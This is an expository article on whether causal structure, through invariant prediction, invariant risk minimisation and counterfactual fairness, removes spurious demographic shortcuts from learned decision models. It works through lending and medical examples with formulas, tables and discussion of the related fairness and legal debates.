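# Does causal structure remove spurious demographic shortcuts from learned decision models?

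## Demographic shortcuts and the case for causal structure

A predictive model takes a demographic shortcut when it relies on a protected attribute, or on a proxy for one, and the attribute's link to the outcome is spurious. A protected attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which a decision should not improperly depend. Models that score loan applications, read X-rays or flag abusive comments learn from past cases, where group membership can correlate with the outcome (the "label") for reasons that will not hold in new cases. Since the mid-2010s, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed training methods that build in assumptions about cause and effect. They hope the resulting models will use information that reflects how the outcome comes about and ignore spurious correlations, including demographic ones.

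Suppose a lender trains a model on ten years of closed loans. The data include each borrower's debt burden at application, how far the borrower later fell behind on payments, and an index of how poor the borrower's neighbourhood is. The lender takes addresses from its current records, and borrowers who fell behind often had to move somewhere cheaper, so the data link poor neighbourhoods with missed payments. Most residents of the city's poorer neighbourhoods are Black. The model gives a bad score to a new applicant who has always lived in one of them and has never missed a payment.

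### Why ordinary training takes the shortcut

The standard recipe, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the function $f$ with the lowest average loss over the pooled training data:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ denotes the inputs, $y_i$ the label, and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong prediction. With squared loss and enough data, the solution is the conditional mean $E[Y\mid X=x]$, the average outcome among people with those inputs. An input therefore affects the prediction whenever it adds information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs give. The formula does not distinguish inputs that cause the outcome from inputs that result from it.

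A three-variable example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, fits the lender closely. Their variables are abstract; relabelled, with $S$ for debt burden, $Y$ for arrears and $N$ for the neighbourhood index (higher is poorer), all as deviations from the average, the equations are:

$$S\leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow S+\text{Gaussian}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad N\leftarrow Y+\text{Gaussian}(0,1)$$

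A least-squares regression of arrears on both inputs gives debt burden the coefficient $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and the neighbourhood index $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. With $\sigma^2=10$ these are 0.09 and 0.91, so debt burden, the only input that causes arrears, gets a tenth of the weight of the index, which only reflects them. On data of the same kind, the fitted rule has a mean squared error of 0.91, against 10 for a rule that uses debt burden alone. But new applicants' addresses cannot yet reflect a default. If the index keeps its old spread but loses its link to arrears, the fitted rule's error rises to about 35.6, while the debt-only rule's error stays at 10. The fitted rule then does worse than predicting the average for every applicant, which gives an error of 20.

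The usual check, testing on held-out data, would not have caught this. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the training distribution and fail on data from a different one. A lender who holds back a random tenth of the file for testing will therefore still see the 0.91. In the paper's medical example, a pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did badly on scans from new hospitals. More data does not help much, since systematic biases survive in very large datasets, so ten times as many loans would only pin down the 0.91 more precisely.

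Deleting the protected attribute does not help either. The lender's file has no race column, but the neighbourhood index serves as a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. There are usually other proxies too. The textbook chapter *Classification*, from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *Fairness and Machine Learning*, explains that a classifier trained without the attribute will find a redundant encoding of it in the remaining features and learn essentially the same function. Even weak proxies can identify a person's group when combined. Take 100 independent features, each differing between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. One feature identifies a person's group correctly 54% of the time, while all 100 together do so 84% of the time. Some data has no column to delete. For example, a classifier can predict a patient's sex from retinal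 photographs with very high accuracy.

### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The lender's graph is debt burden → arrears → neighbourhood. Each arrow represents one of the equations above, and the random terms cover everything the graph leaves out, including how race shapes where people live.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If a housing programme assigned every borrower a neighbourhood, arrears would not change, because no arrow runs from neighbourhood to arrears. In the usual notation, $P(Y\mid do(N=n))=P(Y)$, even though $P(Y\mid N=n)$, the distribution among people observed living in neighbourhood $n$, is quite different. Cancelling part of everyone's debt would change both arrears and addresses. ERM uses only the observed conditional distribution, so it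 cannot distinguish these two interventions.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular person if one variable had been different. For a borrower with a debt burden of 2, arrears of 5 and a neighbourhood index of 6, the equations imply random terms of 3 and 1. Holding those terms fixed, changing one variable and running the equations again gives the counterfactual. With no excess debt, she would have had arrears of 3 and an index of 4. With an index of 0, her arrears would still have been 5, but the regression's prediction for her would have dropped from 5.6 to 0.2. Nobody observes the random terms, so the answer is only as reliable as the equations. Counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person's prediction would be the same had their protected attribute been different, depends on this kind of calculation.

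### What stays fixed when the data change

An environment is a data source with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as one region or one year of lending. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between training and the setting where the lender uses the model. Usually only parts of it change. In a region where rents are similar across neighbourhoods, defaulters have no reason to move, so the link between neighbourhood and default weakens. In another region, households may carry more debt. The probability that a given debt burden leads to arrears could well be the same in both places.

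Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, made this into a condition that a statistician can test. A set of inputs $S^*$ is invariant if, for every pair of environments $e$ and $f$,

$$P\big(Y^e\mid X^e_{S^*}\big)=P\big(Y^f\mid X^f_{S^*}\big)$$

They prove, for linear models, that the complete set of direct causes of the outcome meets this condition as long as the environments differ through interventions on variables other than the outcome. To identify direct causes, they test every set of inputs and keep the variables common to all the sets that pass. Those variables are direct causes, with a stated level of confidence.

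In the lender's equations the regression on debt burden alone has a coefficient of 1 whatever $\sigma^2$ is. The neighbourhood coefficient in the joint regression moves from 0.91 to 0.95 as $\sigma^2$ goes from 10 to 20, which is instability but not much of it, and a lender with few loans per region might miss it. (Strictly, the spread of arrears at a given debt burden also widens with $\sigma^2$, so a test of the full distribution would reject even debt burden. Arjovsky and colleagues ask only that the best predictor stay the same across environments, which is the idea behind invariant risk minimisation.)

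The case for causal structure is that if the link between a neighbourhood marker and default is a by-product of one city's records, it should look different in other records, so a model restricted to relations that hold in every environment would not use it. The lender needs no list of proxies or race column, but it does need data separated by source. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of shuffling all examples together destroys that information.

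Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) also proved, in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, that predicting from an invariant set minimises the worst-case squared error over all test distributions in which that set keeps its relation to the outcome. For average error, they study an extra input of the form $Z=\gamma Y+\text{noise}$, the same form as the neighbourhood index, with $\gamma$ drawn afresh for each environment. When $\gamma$ centres on zero, pooled training has the higher average error. When it centres on some other value, they can show that the invariant rule has the lower average error only once $\gamma$ varies enough between environments. A lender would probably lose accuracy by dropping the neighbourhood index if its link to the outcome were stable nearly everywhere.

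The guarantee depends on conditions that real loan data can easily violate. Peters and colleagues warn that invariance may fail when the inputs omit some direct causes. If job loss also drives arrears and the file does not record it, the relation between debt and arrears can differ from region to region. Invariance can also fail when something acts directly on the outcome, such as when one region grants payment holidays or the lender starts counting 60 days late as default instead of 90. The environments also have to differ, because if they are all alike, an accidental relation passes the test as easily as a causal one. Even when a relation passes, the test shows invariance only across the environments observed. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that nobody can check from training data whether the invariance extends to the next environment, and they doubt that any nontrivial result is possible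 without assuming it.

The test is also limited because it checks only whether a link is stable. If hiring discrimination kept one group poorer in every region, the resulting link between group and default could be as stable as the link between debt and default, and an invariance test would give no grounds for rejecting it.

### Three group criteria

Most work on fairness in machine learning compares groups using the joint distribution of the protected attribute $A$, the outcome $Y$ and either a score $R$ or a yes-or-no decision $\hat Y$, rather than measuring invariance. For the lender, let $Y=1$ mean default and $\hat Y=1$ mean refusal. The conditions below must hold for all groups $a$ and $b$.

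| Criterion | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)$ | The lender refuses the same share of each group |
| Equalised odds | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=b)$ for $y=0,1$ | Among people with the same outcome, refusal rates match |
| Calibration by group | $P(Y=1\mid R=r,A=a)=r$ for every score $r$ | A score of 0.2 goes with a 20% default rate in every group |

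Calibration by group implies sufficiency, a slightly weaker condition under which $Y$ is independent of $A$ given $R$. For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency means that default rates would not differ between groups among refused applicants or among approved ones.

When default rates differ between groups, these criteria generally cannot all hold. Suppose 10% of one group and 20% of the other would default, and the model refuses 70% of future defaulters and 10% of future repayers in both. That satisfies equalised odds. But the lender refuses 16% of the first group and 22% of the second, so demographic parity fails. Among those refused, 44% and 64% respectively would have defaulted, so sufficiency fails too. Demographic parity and sufficiency also conflict with each other, because if both groups had the same spread of scores, and each score meant the same default rate in both, their overall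 default rates would be equal. *Classification* gives the general proofs. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) lists the exceptions, such as a perfect classifier, a random one, or groups with equal rates.

The conflict appears in real credit data. *Classification* applies several cut-off policies to 2003 Federal Reserve figures on the credit scores and repayment of 174,047 people. When the cut-offs maximise profit while keeping acceptance rates equal across groups, the lender approves a share of future delinquents more than three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group.

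Calibration is a questionable test for shortcuts, because ordinary training tends to produce it anyway. The conditional mean that ERM approximates is calibrated for every group that the inputs can identify, and an off-the-shelf random forest predicting income from US census data was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. The lender's neighbourhood-driven model could also be calibrated on its own historical data. More generally, two lenders can produce the same joint distribution of group, score and outcome even if one penalises race directly and the other responds to a real difference in debts, and no statistic computed from that distribution alone can distinguish them.

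### Two meanings of removal

"Removing the shortcut" can mean that the prediction no longer responds to the protected attribute or its spurious stand-ins, or that decisions no longer differ between groups. The debt-only rule achieves the first, since moving an applicant across town does not change the score. But if Black applicants in the region carry heavier debts on average, the rule will still refuse them at a higher rate. A lender could achieve the second by keeping the neighbourhood-driven score and setting a separate cut-off for each race so that refusal rates match, but the lender would then be using race explicitly.

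The overlap between group fairness criteria and robustness can depend on the causal structure. For X-rays, where disease and sex both affect the image, Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, prove that a predictor whose scores are independent of sex given the diagnosis keeps the same average error when the proportions of men and women among the sick and the healthy change. They find that demographic parity conflicts with this robustness.

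Officials who enforce lending law have also had to choose between the two meanings. In an *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest Operations, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that an input to Earnest's refinancing model made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White ones. The input, which Earnest used until September 2017, was the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. This complaint is about outcomes, and a college's default rate could have that effect even if it predicted individual default well. Earnest's staff chose the variable and its weight by hand, so this was not a learned shortcut. Earnest denies the allegations, but it agreed to stop using the variable, according to the Office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

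Federal regulators have since moved the other way. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule in force since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (*CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). On that reading, a lender whose model ignores race does not breach the Act merely because it rejects applicants from one group more often. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, considered it unclear whether courts would agree (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

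## Which links between group and outcome are spurious

Race and default can be correlated in a file of old loans for several reasons. Race may affect income, and income may affect default. Something else may affect both race and default. The lender may have compiled the file in a way that over-represents defaulters from one group, or staff may have recorded defaults differently for different groups. Default can also change something that race affects, such as an address. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues leave the analyst to judge, for each application, whether such a link is spurious, but what a causal method can do about the link depends on how it arose.

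| Route | Example | Does its strength vary between environments? | Does a model using only causes of the label drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated effect | race → income → default | Somewhat: income gaps differ by region, but the effect of income on default may not | No |
| Common cause | religion ← home region → default | Usually, with where borrowers come from | It drops religion but can keep the region |
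| Selection into the data | sex → in the file ← default | Usually, since data collectors have different rules | Yes |
| Biased label | race → recorded default ← true default | Only if recording practices differ | No, if race is an input |
| Marker generated by the label | default → address ← race | Often, with local housing markets | Yes |

### Selection into the data

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female borrowers, and half of each default. (The rate is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple.) It builds its training file from a debt collector that deals mostly with men and a savings bank that serves mostly women. The file ends up with every man who defaulted and every woman who repaid, but only a quarter of the men who repaid and of the women who defaulted. With $A=1$ for men and $Y=1$ for default, the default rate among men in the file is

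$$P(Y=1\mid A=1,\text{in file})=\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.25}=0.8$$

The same calculation gives 0.2 for women. *How to be fair?* (2024) gives the general rule that selection multiplies each group's odds of the outcome by the chance of keeping a positive case divided by the chance of keeping a negative one. Here that ratio is 4 for men and 1/4 for women, so even odds become 4 to 1 for men and 1 to 4 for women.

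We can now add debt to the example as a real cause of default. Half of the men and half of the women have heavy debts, and 70% of those people default, compared with 30% of everyone else. In the file, 63% of the men with light debts defaulted, but only 37% of the women with heavy debts did. A model trained by ERM that has access to sex, or can infer it from first names, will therefore predict default for every man and for no woman. It is right 80% of the time on the file and 50% of the time on new applicants. A rule that uses debt alone is right 70% of the time on both, so correct causal reasoning removes this link.

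The debt-only rule would still look biased to an auditor who tested it on the file. It flags 62% of the men and 38% of the women in the file, because the file contains so many men who defaulted. Among new applicants, it flags half of the men and half of the women.

Dropping sex does not always remove every error. If men were only a fifth of the borrowers and the lender kept cases at the same rates, the default rate in the file for people with heavy debts would be 52% instead of 70%. The debt-only rule would still rank applicants correctly but would understate their risk.

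Selection links tend to vary because they depend on who collected the data. A second lender that kept half of the mismatched cases instead of a quarter would see default rates of 67% and 33%. Veitch and colleagues say a robust model should withstand changes in selection and common causes, with the causal relations held fixed. In one of their examples, a model is trained only on films with at least 100 reviews but will later rate all films.

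Some selection is much more uniform, as when a lender uses one approval policy in every branch. The lender normally learns whether someone repays only if it approved the loan. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) represents this selection in a causal graph and argues that an algorithm that enforces demographic parity on the approved borrowers will fail to achieve it among applicants in general. The argument does not assume that the past decisions were unfair.

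### A common cause

Some protected attributes have no obvious common cause with the outcome. Anthis and Veitch assume that nothing in the model causes $A$, which is plausible for sex but less so for religion. A borrower's home region can affect both their faith and their job prospects, so members of a church may default more often simply because many of them grew up where a mine closed.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways such a link can change between environments, which affect whether invariance methods work. First, the share of each region's people who belong to the church may change while the region's effect on default stays the same. Training for invariance can then show that religion is an unreliable predictor. Second, the region's effect on default may itself change, in which case there is no stable relationship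 to learn and invariant risk minimisation fails. Third, more borrowers may come from the mining region. The region's effects on religion and default then stay the same, but religion's predictive value still changes, and whether invariance training succeeds depends on whether the other inputs carry enough stable information about default.

A model that uses regional unemployment and ignores religion will still refuse church members more often. Whether this is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that causal definitions generally permit differences that come from a common cause, because these are not effects of the protected attribute. Definitions of health disparities, however, do count such differences as disparities.

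### A mediated effect

Suppose 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants have high incomes. Whatever their race, 10% of applicants with high incomes and 30% of those with low incomes would default. Overall, 18% of White applicants and 22% of Black applicants would default.

A model that uses only income assigns each applicant a default risk of 10% or 30%. If the lender approves everyone below 20%, it approves 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and adding race to the inputs would not change them, because race does not help predict default once income is known. The whole gap in approvals remains even though the model uses no spurious link. The approvals also violate equalised odds, because among people who would repay, the lender approves 66% of White applicants and 46% of Black applicants.

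Adding more environments will not remove the racial difference in approvals. In a region where the high-income shares of the two racial groups are 55% and 45%, their default rates are 19% and 21%, so the link between race and default is half as strong. An invariance test on race alone would detect this change. But the relation between income and default is the same in both regions, so income passes the test, and approvals based on income still differ by race.

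### A biased label

Now suppose that 20% of White borrowers and 20% of Black borrowers default, and that income plays no part. Branch staff extend the loans of White borrowers who fall behind, so half of White borrowers' defaults go unrecorded. The recorded default rates are then 10% for White borrowers and 20% for Black borrowers. If staff do this in every region, the false difference is the same in every region's data, so a test of invariance does not remove it.

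The test can even favour race as an input. If 50% of borrowers are White in one region and 80% in another, the recorded default rate is 15% in the first and 12% in the second, so a rule has to use race to be stable across the two regions. With enough data from such regions, the procedure of Peters and colleagues would list race as a direct cause of the outcome. That would be correct, because race does affect whether the records show a default, but recorded default is not the outcome the lender cares about.

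Even if the bias varied between regions, the test might not favor a rule without race. If staff hid half of White borrowers' defaults in one region and a quarter in another, the recorded White default rate would be 10% in the first and 15% in the second, and the test would reject race. But with equal numbers of Black and White borrowers, the overall recorded rate would also differ, at 15% and 17.5%, so the test would reject the rule without race too.

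Training for invariance, like the test, can reject only links that change between environments. Grunenwald and colleagues planted artificial shortcuts in text and varied how much the shortcuts' strength differed between two training environments. They note that when the strength is the same in both, invariant risk minimisation cannot detect any instability and reduces to empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

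Measuring accuracy against the same labels will not reveal the problem either. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, observe that a model that predicted the recorded label perfectly would satisfy equalised odds and sufficiency while reproducing all of the label's bias. They apply this to COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In the data they discuss, the recorded reoffending rate was 52% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Chiappa and Isaac argue that these figures do not reflect the true rates, because police patrol some neighbourhoods much more heavily than others. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives medical examples in which substandard care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis.

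A model can learn this kind of bias only if it can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report an experiment on eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a protected attribute. They relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on the altered data and tested them on correctly labelled images. Where the images carried little information about group, they found no significant loss of accuracy. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as the groups became easier to distinguish. When the groups are hard to distinguish, the classifier has to apply much the same rule to everyone, and the correct labels in the other group mostly outweigh the errors.

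This gives some support for withholding race and its proxies from the lender's model, but doing so would not recover the true risks. With equal group sizes, the model would give every borrower a risk of 15%, which treats the groups alike but is still too low. Anthis and Veitch can guarantee the accuracy of a counterfactually fair model under certain kinds of selection, but not with biased labels, because the training data lack the true ones. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, think that correcting such labels statistically may take assumptions too strong to justify, and suggest relabelling the data by one consistent standard. To do that, the lender would have to search its loan files for the extensions.

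### A marker generated by the label

The lender's neighbourhood index, which reflects arrears but does not cause them, is a marker of this kind. Race also affects where people live, so the index can produce a demographic shortcut even if race and arrears are unrelated.

Suppose that Black borrowers score one point higher on the index than White borrowers at any given level of arrears, and that the total spread of the index is unchanged. The fitted regression puts a weight of 0.91 on the index, so on average it will predict arrears 0.91 higher for a Black borrower than for a White borrower with the same debts and true arrears. A model restricted to causes avoids this error because it ignores the index.

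In this case, adding a race column to the regression would also remove the gap, because least squares would subtract the extra point before using the index as a sign of arrears. Lenders often delete race from the file in the name of fairness, but this deletion causes the model to treat a racial difference in addresses as a difference in arrears.

### The purely spurious condition

Much of the theory that connects causal graphs to independence conditions rests on a formal version of "spurious". Let $X$ be all the inputs and $X_A^{\perp}$ the part of them that $A$ does not affect. Veitch and colleagues call the association between $Y$ and $A$ purely spurious if

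$$Y\perp X\mid X_A^{\perp},A$$

This means that once we know $A$ and the unaffected part of the input, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Veitch and colleagues stated this condition for any attribute that should not influence a prediction, and Anthis and Veitch applied it to protected attributes.

In the selection example, suppose the inputs are debt, which sex does not affect, and first name, which it does. Among men with heavy debts, knowing that someone is called Peter does not help predict default, so the condition holds. The biased label example also meets the condition, because once race and debt are known, a name does not help predict whether the records show a default. The income example fails because race affects income, and income still predicts default among people of the same race. The neighbourhood index fails for a similar reason, because it still helps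 predict arrears among people with the same race and debts.

So the formal condition does not exactly match what causal methods remove. A biased label satisfies it and can persist across any number of environments, while the neighbourhood index violates it and is an obvious shortcut. The meaning of "spurious" is also not entirely settled. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) calls a dependence purely spurious when it arises only through non-causal paths. The biased label does not meet that definition, because race affects what staff record.

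When the condition fails, requiring predictions not to respond to $A$ can exclude useful information. Veitch and colleagues show that a model under this requirement leaves out inputs that $A$ affects, even if they are useful in every environment. The lender that has only income data would have to give every applicant the same score.

### Whether income is a legitimate reason

People have to decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable, because the causal graph does not determine this. If we replace race with age in the income example, so that 60% of applicants over 40 and 40% of younger applicants have high incomes, the arrows and all the numbers stay the same. Yet many people who object to the racial gap in approvals would probably accept the age gap, because they expect earnings to rise over a career but not to depend on race.

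One response is to ask how the income gap came about. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) considers the view that a decision is unfair if it relies on a morally objectionable path, such as one from race to income through discriminatory hiring. The paper finds this view too permissive, because no income-based decision would count as unfair once the hiring is fair. It also discusses an alternative view, that any path from a protected group to the decision is at least a provisional reason to call the decision unfair. People who hold these two views can accept the same causal graph and the same numbers and still disagree about whether a lender is fair.

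The best-known real case is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) reports that men were 14% more likely to be admitted than women. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Chiappa and Isaac argue that the path from gender through department to admission could be fair when judging the college's responsibility but unfair when judging society's, since discouragement may have shaped women's choices. They add that the path would also be unfair if the college had lowered admission rates in the departments women tended to choose.

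Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, include this judgement in their definition of a "resolving variable", which is one that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". They describe two starting points. A sceptic objects to every path from the attribute to the prediction unless a resolving variable blocks it, so the lender would have to defend its use of income. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy, so a critic would have to show that income is a proxy.

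Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables, one generally cannot tell from the joint distribution of the data whether the most accurate predictor discriminates along the remaining paths. The lender needs the causal graph to find the paths and a moral or legal standard to decide which are acceptable.

In practice that standard usually comes from outside the analysis. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, treat which paths are permitted as a question of "business necessity", which social consensus and law normally settle. *PopResume* (2026), a study of automated résumé screening, similarly separates job qualifications from demographic proxies and acknowledges that how each path is judged morally depends on the legal and social setting.

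As a rule of thumb, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will operate and asking whether the path between group and outcome would still exist there. This works well for their medical examples. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a model that analyzes brain scans should use it. If a skin-lesion dataset shows different disease rates by race only because some groups had less access to dermatologists, the model should not learn that difference.

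The rule is less help with income. The racial income gap will persist among next year's applicants, which suggests keeping the path through income. In a labour market without discrimination, some or all of the gap would be gone, which suggests removing at least part of that path. Choosing between these two settings is the same moral question the lender started with.

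## Invariant risk minimisation

The invariance test of Peters and colleagues works on a list of named inputs, such as debt and income, and each added input doubles the number of sets of inputs to test. The raw inputs of a photograph or a written comment are instead pixels or words, and one would not expect a single pixel to cause a diagnosis. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies invariance to features that a model learns from the raw input.

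### The objective and its practical form

IRM splits a model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Training solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments, $R^e$ is the average loss (the "risk") in environment $e$, $w\circ\Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$, and $\bar w$ stands for any alternative classifier. Without the constraint this would be ERM, with each environment counting equally. The constraint means that nobody could improve the predictions in any one environment by refitting $w$ there and leaving $\Phi$ alone. With squared loss or cross-entropy, that holds when the average outcome at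 given feature values is the same everywhere:

$$E[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=E[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for all feature values $h$ that occur in both environments. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, notes that matching averages is a strictly weaker condition than matching the whole distribution of outcomes, which is what Peters and colleagues test.

The problem has two levels because checking any candidate $\Phi$ means refitting $w$ in every environment, which is too slow for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty. They also remove a redundancy. If $\Phi$ doubles its output and $w$ halves its own weights, the predictions do not change, so one can fix $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself. If 1 is the best multiplier in an environment, the slope of that environment's loss with respect to the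 multiplier is zero. This gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The "dummy" classifier $w$ never changes during training. The gradient $\nabla_{w\mid w=1}$ measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ would change if all predictions were scaled slightly. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly a non-zero gradient is penalised, and $\lambda=0$ reduces the objective to ERM.

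### A worked penalty

Suppose the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A group marker $G$, also $\pm1$, agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. A merit feature $S$ agrees with the label in 75% of cases in both environments. Given the label, $G$ and $S$ are independent.

With squared loss, multiplying the predictor $cG$ by $w$ gives a risk of $1-2wcm+w^2c^2$, where $m$ is the average of $GY$ (0.6 in the 80% environment and 0.8 in the 90% one). The gradient at $w=1$ is $2c(c-m)$, which for $0.7G$ is 0.14 in the 80% environment and −0.14 in the 90% one. The risk would fall if the predictions were shrunk in the 80% environment or stretched in the 90% one, so no single scale is best in both. For $0.5S$, the gradient is 0 in both environments.

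| Predictor | Risk, $G$ agrees 80% | Risk, $G$ agrees 90% | Gradients | Risk, $G$ agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7G$ | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.14, −0.14 | 2.61 |
| $0.5S$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| $0.29S+0.60G$ (ERM) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.08, −0.08 | 1.97 |
| Always 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0, 0 | 1.00 |

The summed training risks are 1.02 for $0.7G$ and 1.50 for $0.5S$. Each unit of $\lambda$ adds $0.14^2+0.14^2=0.039$ to the objective for $0.7G$, so $0.5S$ has the lower objective of the two once $\lambda$ passes about 12. ERM would use both inputs, and $\lambda$ must reach about 44 before $0.5S$ has a lower objective than that combined predictor. The last column shows that if the marker's agreement falls to 10% at test, both predictors that use it do worse than predicting 0 for everyone.

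Stable discrimination might instead make $G$ agree with the label in 85% of cases in both environments. The predictor $0.7G$ would then have the same summed risk of 1.02 and zero gradient, so no value of $\lambda$ would favour $S$.

These numbers are based on Colored MNIST, the image test in the original IRM paper. Arjovsky and colleagues took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and labelled 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. A network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, while one trained with IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0% at test. Because a quarter of the labels were flipped, the expected accuracy of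 any model that ignores colour is at most 75%.

The comparison somewhat favoured IRM. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that the IRM team chose IRMv1's settings partly by performance on the test environment and chose ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath's team drew settings at random for both methods, using squared loss, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test error. But the network with the lowest training objective, which a user without test data might well pick, did notably worse at test than predicting 0 for every image.

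### Which features pass, and how many environments it takes

Invariance does not guarantee that an input is causal. Patel shows that, for named inputs, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects, provided the environments vary enough and none of them changes how the causes produce the outcome. These sets can also contain inputs that are neither direct causes nor effects. In the example where race affects income and income affects default, income and race together form an invariant set. Including race is harmless there, because it gets no weight once the model includes income. A non-causal input may do harm when the data omit some causes and it serves as a stable stand-in for them. For instance, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) found in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* that IRM was using comment length in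 a test on toxic comments.

To "vary enough", the environments must meet two requirements, either of which can fail without the other. They must disturb the links from the outcome to its effects, or a marker like the neighbourhood index will pass as invariant. They must also shift the causes, or a set of variables that omits a cause will pass. Invariance is even harder to check on real samples. In Patel's simulations, two natural test designs wrongly rejected invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

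In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) work out how many environments IRM needs when features are learned. In their model, the label shifts the averages of some hidden features by the same amount in every environment, and those of $d_e$ other "environmental" features by amounts that vary between environments. The raw input mixes all these features. If the mixing and $\Phi$ are both linear and there are more than $d_e$ environments, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor, except in degenerate cases. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, the best solution that satisfies IRM's constraint uses environmental features.

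For example, suppose a lender has two proxies, a neighbourhood index and a first-name score, which are independent with variance 1 among people with the same outcome. In region A the index averages $+1$ among defaulters and $-1$ among repayers, while the name score averages $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. In region B these averages are swapped. Neither proxy alone has a stable relationship with default, but their sum averages $+1.5$ and $-1.5$ with variance 2 in both regions. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both, so the sum meets IRM's invariance condition and also improves prediction. In a third region where neither proxy is related to default, the sum would not predict default either. Training on that region as well would have shown that the sum is not invariant. By the same logic, a lender with twenty such proxies would need at least 21 regions.

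Arjovsky and colleagues' own guarantee for linear regression also requires many environments, more than $d-r+d/r$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features that $\Phi$ keeps. They call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

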